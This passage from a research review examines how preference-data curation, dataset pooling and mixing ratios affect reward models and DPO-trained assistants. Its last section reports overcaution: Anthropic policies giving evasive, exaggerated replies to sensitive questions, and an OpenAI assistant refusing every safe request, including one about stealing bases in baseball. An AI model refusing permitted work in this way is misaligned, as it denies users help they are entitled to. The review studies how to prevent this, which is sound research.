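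In the second stage, which involved no human annotators, the researchers used the best reward model from the first stage to check tens of millions more pairs. The language models judged a pair again only if the reward model disagreed with its recorded order. In another check, the researchers trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if this model agreed with its label and so did either the language models or the best reward model.

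The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 88.6. Many of the discarded pairs must therefore have been labeled wrong, and dropping them, as UltraMix does, wastes information.

In experiments on an earlier version with 16 million pairs, training on an extra 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the model trained on the starting set, but performance kept rising with curated data. The reward model passed the previous best after about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the total. That figure was measured partway through a longer training run, so it doesn't show how well a separate dataset of 290,000 pairs would do.

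The best evidence on what made the difference comes from a test of the first round alone. Liu and colleagues added a random sample of unverified pairs to the starting data and compared ways of filtering the sample. Filtering with labels from language models that saw no human examples improved the score by only 0.1 points. Adding similar human-checked examples to the models' prompts raised it by another 0.9 points. Filtering by human annotators raised the score 2.3 points above the starting model's.

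The instructions given to the annotators mattered as well:

| How people checked the pairs | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With suggested criteria | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With criteria, search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked on three different subsets, whose results already differed by up to 0.6 points before the check. The gain from quick judgements could therefore be due to the choice of subset, but the gain from careful ones is much too large for that. Paying people to look at a pair may achieve little unless they also have the time and tools to find out which answer is right.

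### Pairs that a filter shouldn't remove

A filter can improve the skill it was built for and weaken another. When Xu and colleagues filtered a safety dataset before training with DPO, the model became less helpful. A likely reason is that a filter that keeps only pairs with a clear difference in safety would discard pairs in which both responses are safe. Those pairs show which response is more useful, even though they contain nothing about when to refuse.

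UltraMix needed its later steps for a similar reason. Its benchmarks don't measure refusals or conversation, so the scores wouldn't show whether the filters weakened those skills.

### When the filter and the judge agree too easily

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain two equally good answers of different lengths, and annotators preferred the shorter answer in half of them. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher would contradict those 500 labels. Removing those pairs would leave only the 500 in which annotators preferred the longer answer. A judge with the same bias would then score a model trained on the remaining pairs higher than one trained on all 1,000.

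Reward models are similar enough for this to be a concern. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. FsfairX, the reward model used to build UltraMix, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets it was used to check. Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with an older Skywork reward model on two of the datasets and found a similar spread of reward gaps. That doesn't show that both models' scores contradict the labels on the same pairs, or that either model is right about those pairs.

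The risk is greatest where a language model also judges the outcome. Pan, Cai and colleagues defined quality with a reward model and measured its effect mainly with AlpacaEval 2. Huang and Goyal used one reward model to label and compare pairs, and GPT-4o-mini to grade the trained policies. Both sets of results could partly reflect biases that the models share.

The evidence for UltraMix is stronger on this point because most of its benchmarks have known answers or a program that checks the output, so a model can't improve on GSM8K just by writing in a style that FsfairX likes. Skywork-Reward-V2 used human-checked labels during curation, and its benchmarks include human preferences and answers known to be correct. On the correctness test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.4, compared with 64.4 for the previous best open model. Shared taste can't easily explain a gain of that size. But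 these benchmarks test reward models, and better scores on such tests have carried over only weakly to trained policies.

### The missing random subset

None of these comparisons includes a random subset of the same size as the filtered dataset. The experiments on pair quality kept the prompts and the number of pairs fixed, but they tested how to choose two responses for a prompt, not which pairs to remove.

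The first-round test of Skywork-Reward-V2 comes closest to answering this question, because it compared filtered versions of a sample with the full sample. The filtered versions did better with fewer pairs, which is direct evidence that careful filtering can beat keeping every pair. A smaller random sample would probably not have matched them, unless the unverified pairs were so harmful that having fewer of them helped.

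It is still unclear whether UltraMix's gain comes from its balance of tasks or from its choice of individual pairs. A researcher could test this by training on 190,000 random pairs from the Tülu 3 mix, and on another random 190,000 with the same share of each task as UltraMix. If the task-matched sample scored about 56 on Llama, the rebalancing would explain the gain and the reward model would have added little. If it scored near 54, the choice of individual pairs would explain the gain. One run on UltraMix takes about eight hours on eight GPUs, so three samples of each kind, or six runs, would take about two days.

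Until someone runs that test, removing disputed pairs is a reasonable default for a DPO developer who already has a good reward model. Developers who set stricter thresholds on quality or reward gap need to test every skill the assistant should keep. A developer who can pay for human annotation would probably gain more from a small, carefully verified set that can guide the automatic labels than from another automatic filter.

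## When combined sources help and when they interfere

Pooling preference datasets can raise a reward model's test scores without improving the assistant trained with it. With DPO, one pool of chat and coding data produced a worse assistant than either dataset did alone, while other pools produced better assistants than any of their component datasets did. The outcome seems to depend on each source's share of the pool, how long training continues after the model has learned a source, and whether the sources agree.

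### A better reward model without a better policy

Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback alone and another on their capped mixture, which adds Nectar, StackExchange, HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and PRM800k. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Policy average after PPO |
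|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, pooled | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, pooled | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

At 13B, the five extra datasets added 18.8 points on RewardBench and 1.4 on best-of-16, but the policy's average fell by 0.6. At 70B, they added almost nothing on RewardBench, slightly lowered the best-of-16 score and lowered the policy's average by one point. Performance on grade-school mathematics fell at both sizes, even though the researchers had included PRM800k for its mathematics. PRM800k makes up only 2.7% of the pool.

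This may be partly because a reward model has to handle a broad range of inputs to score well on RewardBench, whereas during PPO it only has to rank one policy's responses. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback may already do that well enough.

Ivison and colleagues suspect that the 70B result arose because StackExchange's coding pairs are noisy and the larger model has more capacity to fit the noise. The pooled 70B reward model fell furthest behind its 13B counterpart on RewardBench's reasoning section, which is mostly code. The label-flipping tests of Shen and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since the base version of Llama 2 lost more accuracy than two smaller models. But Ivison and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly by training a pooled reward model without StackExchange.

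The pooled models may also have been at a disadvantage because all the PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback, so the policy was rarely trained on the tasks that the other five datasets cover. Another experiment in the paper provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's, then cut the total back to 60,908, so that about 40% of the prompts were new. The policies trained with the pooled reward models got worse, falling from 61.6 to 60.9 at 13B and from 61.8 to 61.1 at 70B. Their coding scores fell by 3.0 and 1.2 points, while coding scores held steady or rose for the policies trained with the UltraFeedback reward models.

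In all four comparisons (two sizes, each with two sets of prompts), pooling lowered the policy's average by about a point, and its GSM8K score by about four points. But these comparisons use only four reward models, and the paper reports two averages for the same PPO setting that differ by half a point. The results are therefore stronger evidence that pooling didn't help than that it did harm.

Either the size of the pool or its variety could have raised the RewardBench score at 13B, and these results can't separate the two. The pool has more than four times as many pairs as UltraFeedback, so the pooled reward models received about 508 updates instead of 119. Training a reward model on a random 60,908 pairs from the pool would show which mattered. If that model scored close to 79.8, variety would be the likely cause.

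### Three pools under DPO

*AutoMixAlign* reports tests of pooling with DPO. Its authors, most of them at Amazon, started from Zephyr 7B SFT, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They trained a "specialist" on each dataset separately, then trained "generalists" on three combinations:

- Chatbot Arena for chat and CodeUltraFeedback, a set of programming comparisons, for code
- UltraFeedback for chat and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety
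- Chatbot Arena, CodeUltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF together

IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 measure chat, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of short Python tasks) measure coding, and ToxiGen measures safety, here as the percentage of responses that aren't toxic. The table gives the average over the tests relevant to each combination.

| Training | Chat and code | Chat and safety | Chat, code and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
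| SFT model | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Best single dataset | 38.82 | 45.23 | 46.97 |
| Proportional mixing | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Uniform mixing | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Equal average of the specialists | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| Adaptive resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |

In the chat-and-code test, proportional mixing gave a lower average score than the SFT model and both specialists (38.68 and 38.82). Most of the drop was in coding. Mixing lowered the MBPP score from 49.9 to 37.8, while training on chat alone lowered it only to 44.6 and training on code alone raised it to 52.2. The mixed model coded worse than even the chat specialist, so mixing did not produce a compromise between the two sources.

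Pooling did much better in the other two tests, but mainly because of ToxiGen. Safety data alone raised the ToxiGen score from 51.6 to 100, and proportional mixing with safety data kept it above 99.9. Without ToxiGen, the proportional mixture of three datasets averaged 38.7 on the remaining tests, about the same as the chat and code specialists. The extra datasets made one model safe with little loss elsewhere, but they didn't make it better at chat and code than a model trained on one dataset.

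That 38.7 is also hard to reconcile with the first test. Adding safety pairs to the chat and code pairs raised the average on the same four tests by 3.6 points and brought the MBPP score back to 50.0, yet safety pairs have no obvious way to improve a model's Python. The researchers evaluated only one model for each method and combination, so some of the drop in the first test may come from an unlucky run. They also chose which saved copy of each model to test by its accuracy on preference pairs, which may not select the copy that codes best.

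### How the adaptive method works

The method trains one model to match each specialist on the specialist's own dataset. It has five steps:

1. Train a specialist on each dataset with DPO.
2. Record each specialist's loss on every pair in its dataset.
3. Start training the generalist on all the datasets, and compute how far its loss on each pair exceeds the specialist's.
4. After each batch, give more weight to the datasets with the larger average excess.
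5. Update the generalist on the excess loss, and repeat from step 3.

For a pair $z$ from dataset $i$, with $\theta$ for the generalist's parameters and $\theta_i$ for the specialist's, the excess loss is

$$\mathcal{E}_i(\theta,z) = \max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta,z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_i,z),\ 0\}$$

Taking the maximum with zero clips the loss, so a pair stops affecting training once the generalist does as well as the specialist on it. Training aims to minimize the largest average excess across the datasets.

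In the reweighting version, each batch contains the same number of pairs from every dataset on average. If $\bar{\mathcal{E}}_i$ is dataset $i$'s average excess in the batch, the weights follow

$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i\,e^{\bar{\mathcal{E}}_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\bar{\mathcal{E}}_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i = 0.9\,q_i + \frac{0.1}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of datasets and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training uses. Suppose chat has an excess of 0.3 and code an excess of 0.1, starting from equal weights. After one batch, chat's weight is 54%. After ten batches with the same excesses, it is 84%. The last term keeps every dataset's weight at 5% or more when there are two.

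The resampling version draws pairs from each dataset with probability equal to its weight $q_i$, so little computation goes to datasets with low weights. It also divides each dataset's excess loss by the current $q_i$ before updating, so when every batch contains all the datasets, the weights settle in proportion to the excess losses. In the chat-and-code run, the weight first moved towards chat, which had the larger excess loss, and then back towards code as the gap narrowed.

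Resampling has a clear advantage over reweighting when there are many small datasets. In one experiment, the researchers combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a 250-pair coding set and treated each copy as a separate task. Reweighting drew equally from all eleven datasets, so one pass included only about 1,136 safety examples. The ToxiGen score peaked at 90% with reweighting but quickly reached almost 100% with resampling.

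### Clipping matters as much as the weights

The method changes both each dataset's share of the mixture and the loss. The paper's tests on the three-dataset pool let readers compare the two changes, because subtracting the specialist's loss without clipping leaves the DPO updates unchanged.

| Share of each dataset | Ordinary DPO loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44.96 | 52.05 |
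| Adaptive resampling | 51.42 | 53.18 |

Either change alone recovers most of the difference. With equal shares, clipping raised the MBPP score from 27.7 to 52.2. The researchers attribute the lower score to overfitting. In the run with resampling but no clipping, the generalist had a lower loss on CodeUltraFeedback than the specialist within half a pass through the data, and ended with a lower MBPP score than the SFT model. A developer who sees coding scores fall after adding coding pairs might therefore try stopping training on those pairs earlier before looking for a conflict with the chat data.

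Adaptive reweighting beat uniform mixing by 9.42 points on the three-dataset pool, the largest gain the paper reports, but uniform mixing did especially badly on that pool. The gain over proportional mixing was 3.4 points.

The weights may not need to keep changing during training. When the researchers fixed them at their average from an earlier resampling run, reweighting lost only 0.3 points, while resampling lost 2.5 and ended slightly below proportional mixing. A good fixed mixture may sometimes be enough, but a developer still has to find it.

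Finding it this way takes about twice as many updates as one ordinary DPO run, however many datasets there are, because the specialists' runs together use each pair as often as the generalist's run does. The specialists can also be trained in parallel. Testing every combination of sources would take far more compute.

### Size, loss scale and disagreement

A large dataset can crowd out a small one. This probably happened in the chat-and-safety test, where switching from proportional to uniform mixing raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 6.9 to 15.5 and barely changed ToxiGen. But uniform mixing made little difference for the chat-and-code pool and lowered the three-dataset average by 6 points. Uniform mixing doesn't adjust for how fast the model learns each dataset, and repeating a small dataset's pairs encourages overfitting.

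Datasets can also differ in their lowest achievable loss. Suppose the better response is always clear, but 30% of the chat labels and 10% of the code labels are random flips. A model that doesn't memorise the errors can't get its average loss below 0.61 on chat or 0.33 on code. If its current losses are 0.64 and 0.50, a method that prioritises the highest loss will concentrate on chat, where the loss can fall by only 0.03. A method that prioritises the highest excess loss, which is the current loss minus the minimum, will correctly concentrate on code, where the loss can fall by 0.17.

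A weakness of the adaptive method is that it estimates how low the loss can go by measuring each specialist on the same pairs that the specialist trained on for three passes. A specialist that has memorised a wrong label will have a low loss on that pair, and the generalist then has to memorise the label too to match that loss. A developer could avoid this by training two specialists on separate halves of each dataset and scoring each half with the specialist that hadn't seen it.

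No choice of weights can settle a real disagreement between sources. If one dataset's annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time and another's choose the shorter one 70% of the time, an equal mixture teaches the model to be indifferent. Its loss is 0.69 on both datasets, whereas a model trained on only one would reach 0.61 on that one, and further training won't close the gap. With three times as much data from the first group, the model will favour the longer answer 60% of the time. Adaptive weights would push it back towards indifference, whatever the size of the two groups. This counts both groups' preferences equally, which a developer may not want.

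The conflict disappears if the prompt is enough to determine which preference applies. The model can then learn to explain at length in conversation and be brief in code reviews. *AutoMixAlign* assumes that language models are usually flexible enough to match all the specialist models at once. That assumption is reasonable for chat and code but less likely to hold when two groups of annotators judge the same kinds of questions, which the paper's experiments don't test.

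### Averaging separately trained models

A developer can also avoid mixing the data at all, by averaging the specialists' parameters. For two specialists, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

where $\lambda$ is the first specialist's share. An equal average beat proportional mixing in all three tests, by 4.3 points on chat and code, 1.1 on chat and safety, and about half a point on all three. The training costs about the same, since the specialists together process the same pairs as one pooled run.

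Rebalancing a merged model takes another evaluation but no further training. On chat and code, a blend with 75% of the chat specialist scored 40.43, slightly above adaptive resampling but below reweighting. The researchers compared three blends on the final benchmarks, which gives the best one a small advantage. The blend still scored lower on MBPP than the SFT model, at 48.2.

The balance matters more for safety. A blend of 75% UltraFeedback specialist and 25% safety specialist scored 78 on ToxiGen, compared with almost 100 for an equal blend. Adaptive reweighting beat every blend in all three tests, so averaging is better as a low-compute first attempt than as a substitute for training on the combined data.

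### Testing one domain at a time

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a simpler way to find out what each source contributes to DPO. The Allen Institute's team built a near-uniform baseline of 100,000 preference pairs. To test a domain such as coding, they trained on 50,000 pairs from the baseline and 50,000 from that domain. Every run used the same number of pairs, so dataset size did not affect the comparison.

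When the team added data from a domain, the gains did not always appear in that domain. Adding mathematics pairs may therefore fail to raise a weak mathematics score, while pairs from another domain might raise it. The team then compared nine candidate mixtures.

A drop in performance in these tests is harder to interpret than a gain. Suppose the baseline has 10,000 pairs from each of ten domains, and the coding mixture replaces half of each domain's pairs with coding pairs. The mixture then has 55,000 coding pairs but only 5,000 from each other domain. If mathematics performance drops, the cause may be interference from the added coding pairs or the removal of 5,000 mathematics pairs. Training on only the 50,000 remaining baseline pairs would help distinguish the two.

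The team could not feasibly repeat all these experiments for their reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. Instead, they took the three prompt mixtures that had worked best for ordinary responses, generated new responses with reasoning models, and kept the best-performing mixture. It has 200,000 preference pairs, with prompts from 21 sources. This approach assumes that mixtures that work well for short answers also work well for long reasoning, but the team tested only three of them on reasoning models.

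The same team's tests on supervised fine-tuning show how widely the effects of added data can spread. In these tests, the team added as many as 100,000 examples to a base of 100,000 instead of replacing half of the base.

| Training data | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | IFEval | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 39.2 |
| Base and multilingual data | 54.4 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 39.6 | 41.9 |
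| Base and chat | 58.3 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Base and instructions with constraints | 64.1 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| Base and SYNTHETIC-2 (verified answers) | 66.5 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 53.4 | 47.3 |

Training on examples of following constraints nearly doubled the IFEval score, as expected, but also added 11.7 points on general knowledge. It lowered HumanEval by 10.4 points but barely changed MBPP, the other coding test. Someone who used only HumanEval would conclude that the constraint data badly damages coding. The base examples also contained long reasoning, so some of the gains may come from teaching the model to answer ordinary questions properly.

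### Mixing ways of building pairs

Sources can complement each other even when they cover the same prompts. *Olmo 3* reports complementary gains from combining two kinds of preference pairs for its non-reasoning models. One kind matches a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, as Geng and colleagues did. The other consists of pairs judged by a language model, as in UltraFeedback.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training Qwen2 1.5B on the mixed preference dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 raised its average on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points. Training instead on one of five datasets that each took responses from a single pair of models raised it by 0.55 points on average and 1.3 at best. IFEval accounts for about two fifths of the mixed dataset's gain. The mixed dataset used both more response models and a judge, so the comparison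 doesn't show which made the difference.

A filtered pool can also keep the strengths of several datasets. When Djuhera and colleagues trained the same small OLMo 2 model, their final UltraMix scored 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than the best of its five source datasets on all nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. The Tülu 3 mix was the strongest source on six tests, and a different dataset led on each of the other three.

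### Human and AI labels in one pool

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, so a developer can easily collect more of them. Driss and colleagues tested what happens when AI labels outnumber human labels by more than two to one. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge 155,577 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had already judged, and its choice matched the human one 68% of the time.

They then trained small reward models, with half a billion parameters, on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 AI labels for different pairs, and on both together. They tested the models on human preferences for expert-level prompts. With ordinary training, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss and the AI labels alone gave the highest. Adding the AI labels to the human labels more than tripled the size of the dataset but made the reward model worse.

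This result is worse than random errors would suggest. If the 32% disagreement were random, each AI label would still carry about 13% as much information as a human one on evenly matched pairs, so 110,000 of them would be equivalent to about 14,000 human labels. Gemini's preferences probably differ from people's in consistent ways. Part of the effect could also arise because this comparison uses loss rather than accuracy, and conflicting labels can raise the loss without changing the ranking.

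Learned weights changed the order: the combined labels did best, and the AI labels alone came close to the human labels. The method identified helpful AI-labelled pairs without a hand-written rule for recognising them.

### How the weights are learned

The researchers begin with a weight of 1 for every pair and a small target set of trusted preferences, here 3,000 expert-level pairs. They train the reward model for part of a run, often a tenth, and calculate how a small change to each pair's weight would have changed the loss on the target set, a quantity called the metagradient. They raise a pair's weight if doing so would have lowered the target loss, reduce it otherwise, and set any negative weight to zero. Training then continues with the new weights, and restarts from the original model at the end of the run. Most experiments used five to fifteen runs.

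A single training step shows what the metagradient measures. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$. The effect of pair $i$'s weight on the target loss $L'$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L'(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L'(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

When the pair and the target set would push the parameters in similar directions, the right-hand side is negative and the pair gains weight. Driss and colleagues found that this one-step version worked much worse than calculating the effect over a longer stretch of training. A pair's value can depend on what the model learns later.

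A separate weight for each pair can't be applied to pairs added later, so the researchers also trained a formula that computes a weight from a numerical description of the prompt and the two responses. The formula has 4,609 adjustable numbers, regardless of dataset size. They trained it with the half-billion-parameter model and 50,000 pairs, then used it unchanged on a pool about three times as large and with reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. It beat equal weights at every size, so a developer can do the compute-intensive work of training the formula on a small model.

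To test the method on bad data, the researchers combined 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary human pairs with 10,000 pairs that Arena, the company behind the site, had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged pairs hurt ordinary training most when they made up a large share of the data. Learned weights undid the damage in almost every case, and the bots' weights fell even though the method had no access to the flags.

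In the larger mixtures, the loss on unseen expert pairs began to rise while the target loss was still falling, because the weights were overfitting to the 3,000 target pairs. The researchers used 100 further pairs to decide when to stop, so a developer needs trusted data beyond the target pairs.

Trusted pairs can also be used directly as training data. With science, mathematics and coding pairs, the researchers compared training on all of them, using all of them as the target set, and keeping 250 as the target set while training on the rest. The third option gave the lowest loss at every number of pairs they tried, up to 6,796.

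What the reward model learns depends heavily on the target for which the data weights are chosen. When it was trained on all the human pairs with equal weights, its loss on the technical pairs was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 expected from guessing. Using weights learned for the technical pairs lowered the loss to 0.557. This raised the typical probability it gave to the right answer from about 52% to 57%, which is still modest for a specialised reward model.

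None of these experiments trained a policy, so the benefit to users is unknown. The pooled reward model of Ivison and colleagues gained far more on RewardBench and still didn't produce a better assistant. All seven authors list Arena or a company called Hiddenweights among their affiliations, and Arena supplied the human training data, the bot flags and the expert pairs. The technical pairs came from HelpSteer3 and PRM800k, so the result on them is somewhat more independent. An outside group could train policies with weighted and unweighted reward models on the same prompts, tune the KL penalty for each, and have people compare the responses.

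## How the mixture changes refusals, flattery and length

A preference mixture can change how readily an assistant refuses, how much it flatters users and how long its answers are. The evidence is strongest for refusals. In controlled tests, the balance between harmful and harmless prompts changed how often models refused, and a few hundred well-chosen harmless prompts prevented more needless refusals than thousands of ordinary ones. The best-known case of flattery comes from a developer's account of one failed update.

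### Opposite lessons from helpful and harmless data

If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, the most obliging reply is also the most harmful. Bai and colleagues measured how far their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflict by training reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so differences in dataset size did not affect the results.

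Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. For example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data may always have given a higher score to the reply that did more of what the user asked, which is wrong when the request is harmful.

Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data could learn when each preference applied, because the prompt usually shows whether a request is harmful. Larger models did this better and were less sensitive to the proportions of the two. In another test, multiplying the loss on harmlessness data by 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

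Other combinations of data don't necessarily conflict this way. When the researchers combined their comparisons with the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, large reward models did as well on each set as models trained on that set alone. Meta avoided the conflict in Llama 2 by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

### How an assistant becomes evasive

Earlier in the same project, many of Anthropic's RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. They might tell a user who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

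The way the harmlessness data was collected contributed to this. At each turn, crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. This was a good way to find the model's weaknesses, but the conversations got worse as they went on, so later turns rarely contained an excellent reply to a harmful request. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but had few examples of what the assistant should do instead.

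A flat refusal was therefore enough to score well. By the end of training, the policy's replies to provocative prompts scored near the top of the range in the harmlessness data, while its replies to ordinary requests had typical helpfulness scores. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped, because refusing is easy to learn and hard to improve on if it counts as the least harmful reply. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful, and perhaps talk the user out of it. They planned to collect new data in which crowdworkers chose the *best* reply.

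In the meantime, they partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. To see why this can work, suppose a policy can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless but sensitive ones. Compared with answering, refusing earns 2 more points of reward on a harmful request and 1 fewer on a harmless one. Refusing everything then earns more reward than answering everything only if more than a third of the prompts are harmful. A policy that can distinguish the requests does best by refusing only the harmful ones, whatever their share.

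In this part of the paper, a developer describes its own project. It gives no refusal rates before and after the change, so another developer can't determine from it what share of helpfulness prompts to use.

### Too few rejected refusals

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a more extreme failure at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They added human safety comparisons to a much larger set of helpfulness comparisons, trained a reward model and ran PPO. In their evaluation, the resulting assistant produced no unsafe answers but also refused every safe request.

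Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The problem was that refusals appeared as the good response three times as often as they appeared as the bad one. Annotators ranked a polite refusal highest for harmful prompts, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal that could be ranked low.

A reward model that ignored the prompt and looked only at whether a response refuses would give refusals a reward bonus of $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$, because refusing wins 75% of the relevant comparisons in this data. The real reward model was slightly less crude, but it scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers to safe prompts.

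The researchers fixed the data by replacing one of the weaker responses to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. In the simplified example, refusing would now win half the time and earn no bonus, so the reward model would have to use the prompt to do any better. The next assistant no longer refused everything. This is persuasive evidence, even though it came from a repair rather than a planned experiment, because the behaviour changed when the researchers corrected a specific imbalance.

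Even with the corrected data, the assistant was overcautious. Asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it said it couldn't help. The researchers compared it with an assistant trained only on helpfulness data and with one trained by their own method, which adds a rule-based score to the helpfulness reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is mainly a language model's estimate of whether a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it refuses, apologises or criticises the user. The weights $w_i$ come from artificial examples that the researchers ranked according to a written safety policy. If the assistant refuses a safe request during training, this score directly penalises the refusal, even if the preference data contains no similar one.

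| Training data or method | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and corrected human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based score | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Members of the research team judged these responses without knowing which model had written them. The assistant trained on human data was the safest, but it refused about 15% of safe requests, five times as many as the assistant trained with the rule-based score. The gap in percentage points was smaller on the relevant harmless prompts from XSTest, where the two assistants refused 4.5% and 0.5% respectively.

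Annotators can also teach a model habits that nobody asked for. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

### Building both kinds of pair

A developer can avoid this imbalance by building safety pairs for harmful and harmless prompts together:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
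|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A refusal or a safe alternative | An answer with harmful content |
| Harmless | A useful answer | A needless refusal |

Even if refusing is right in half the pairs and wrong in the other half, the wording of the refusals could still reveal which response is preferred. If every needless refusal begins with the same apology and the justified ones don't, a reward model can learn to penalize that apology without learning when to refuse. The OpenAI team's list of 50 refusals carried some of this risk. Drawing chosen and rejected refusals from the same pool would remove that clue.

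The number of pairs also matters less than what they compare. A dataset could contain a thousand harmful prompts and a thousand harmless ones about recipes, but a reward model could separate them by topic and still mishandle a harmless question about stealing bases in baseball.

### Changing the ratio of prompts

In their main reinforcement learning runs, Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful prompts, which called for a firm refusal, and harmless prompts, which called for an answer. They also varied this ratio with a smaller policy and found a clear tradeoff between avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals.

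In a separate test, raising the share of safety-related prompts in the whole reinforcement learning mixture improved safety but slightly increased needless refusals. The style of refusals improved most, becoming closer to the short, non-judgmental reply required by the safety policy.

A third kind of prompt came from users who mention self-harm. The policy was to respond sympathetically, decline to give methods, and encourage the user to seek help. These prompts were initially about a quarter as common as those calling for an ordinary answer, and the assistant responded to them poorly. Making the two equally common improved the responses without harming the other safety measures.

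These controlled tests vary the prompts used in reinforcement learning but not the preference pairs. With a fixed reward, more harmful prompts give the policy more training in refusing. Adding harmful pairs to a preference dataset changes the reward itself, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained a separate "teacher" model for safety and alignment, and its safety training used five harmful tasks for each harmless one. A language model judged each response. A response to a harmless request succeeded if it answered the request, and a response to a harmful one succeeded if it refused or steered the conversation elsewhere.

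Safety tasks made up only 5% of the teacher's reinforcement learning mixture, so harmful tasks in the safety set were about 4.2% of the whole mixture and harmless ones about 0.8%. The other 95% could still reward the model for answering, so the high ratio of harmful to harmless tasks would not necessarily make the assistant evasive. Readers can infer little about an assistant's overall incentives from the ratio within a safety dataset unless the developer also reports that dataset's share of the mixture.

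The teacher became more cautious during reinforcement learning. Its score for handling harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Reflection AI then trained the final model to imitate both this teacher and another trained for general ability, which lowered the harmful-request score by 4.4% and raised the rate of answering harmless requests by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model scored about 3.5% higher on harmful requests than the supervised fine-tuned model and answered harmless ones about 1.6% less often.

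On Reflection AI's own conversational safety test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The company reports no runs with other ratios, so we can't tell whether a 1:1 mixture would have reduced needless refusals or made the model less safe.

In early versions, increasing the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and training recipe cut needless refusals by 48.7% but lowered the score on harmful requests by 3.1%. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger reward models handle a mixture of helpful and harmless data better. A mixing ratio tuned on a small model may therefore not suit a larger one.

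### Harmless prompts that look harmful

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which harmless examples prevent needless refusals. They trained models with supervised fine-tuning, pairing harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with answers. They suspected that models were learning to refuse harmless wording that happened to appear in the harmful prompts.

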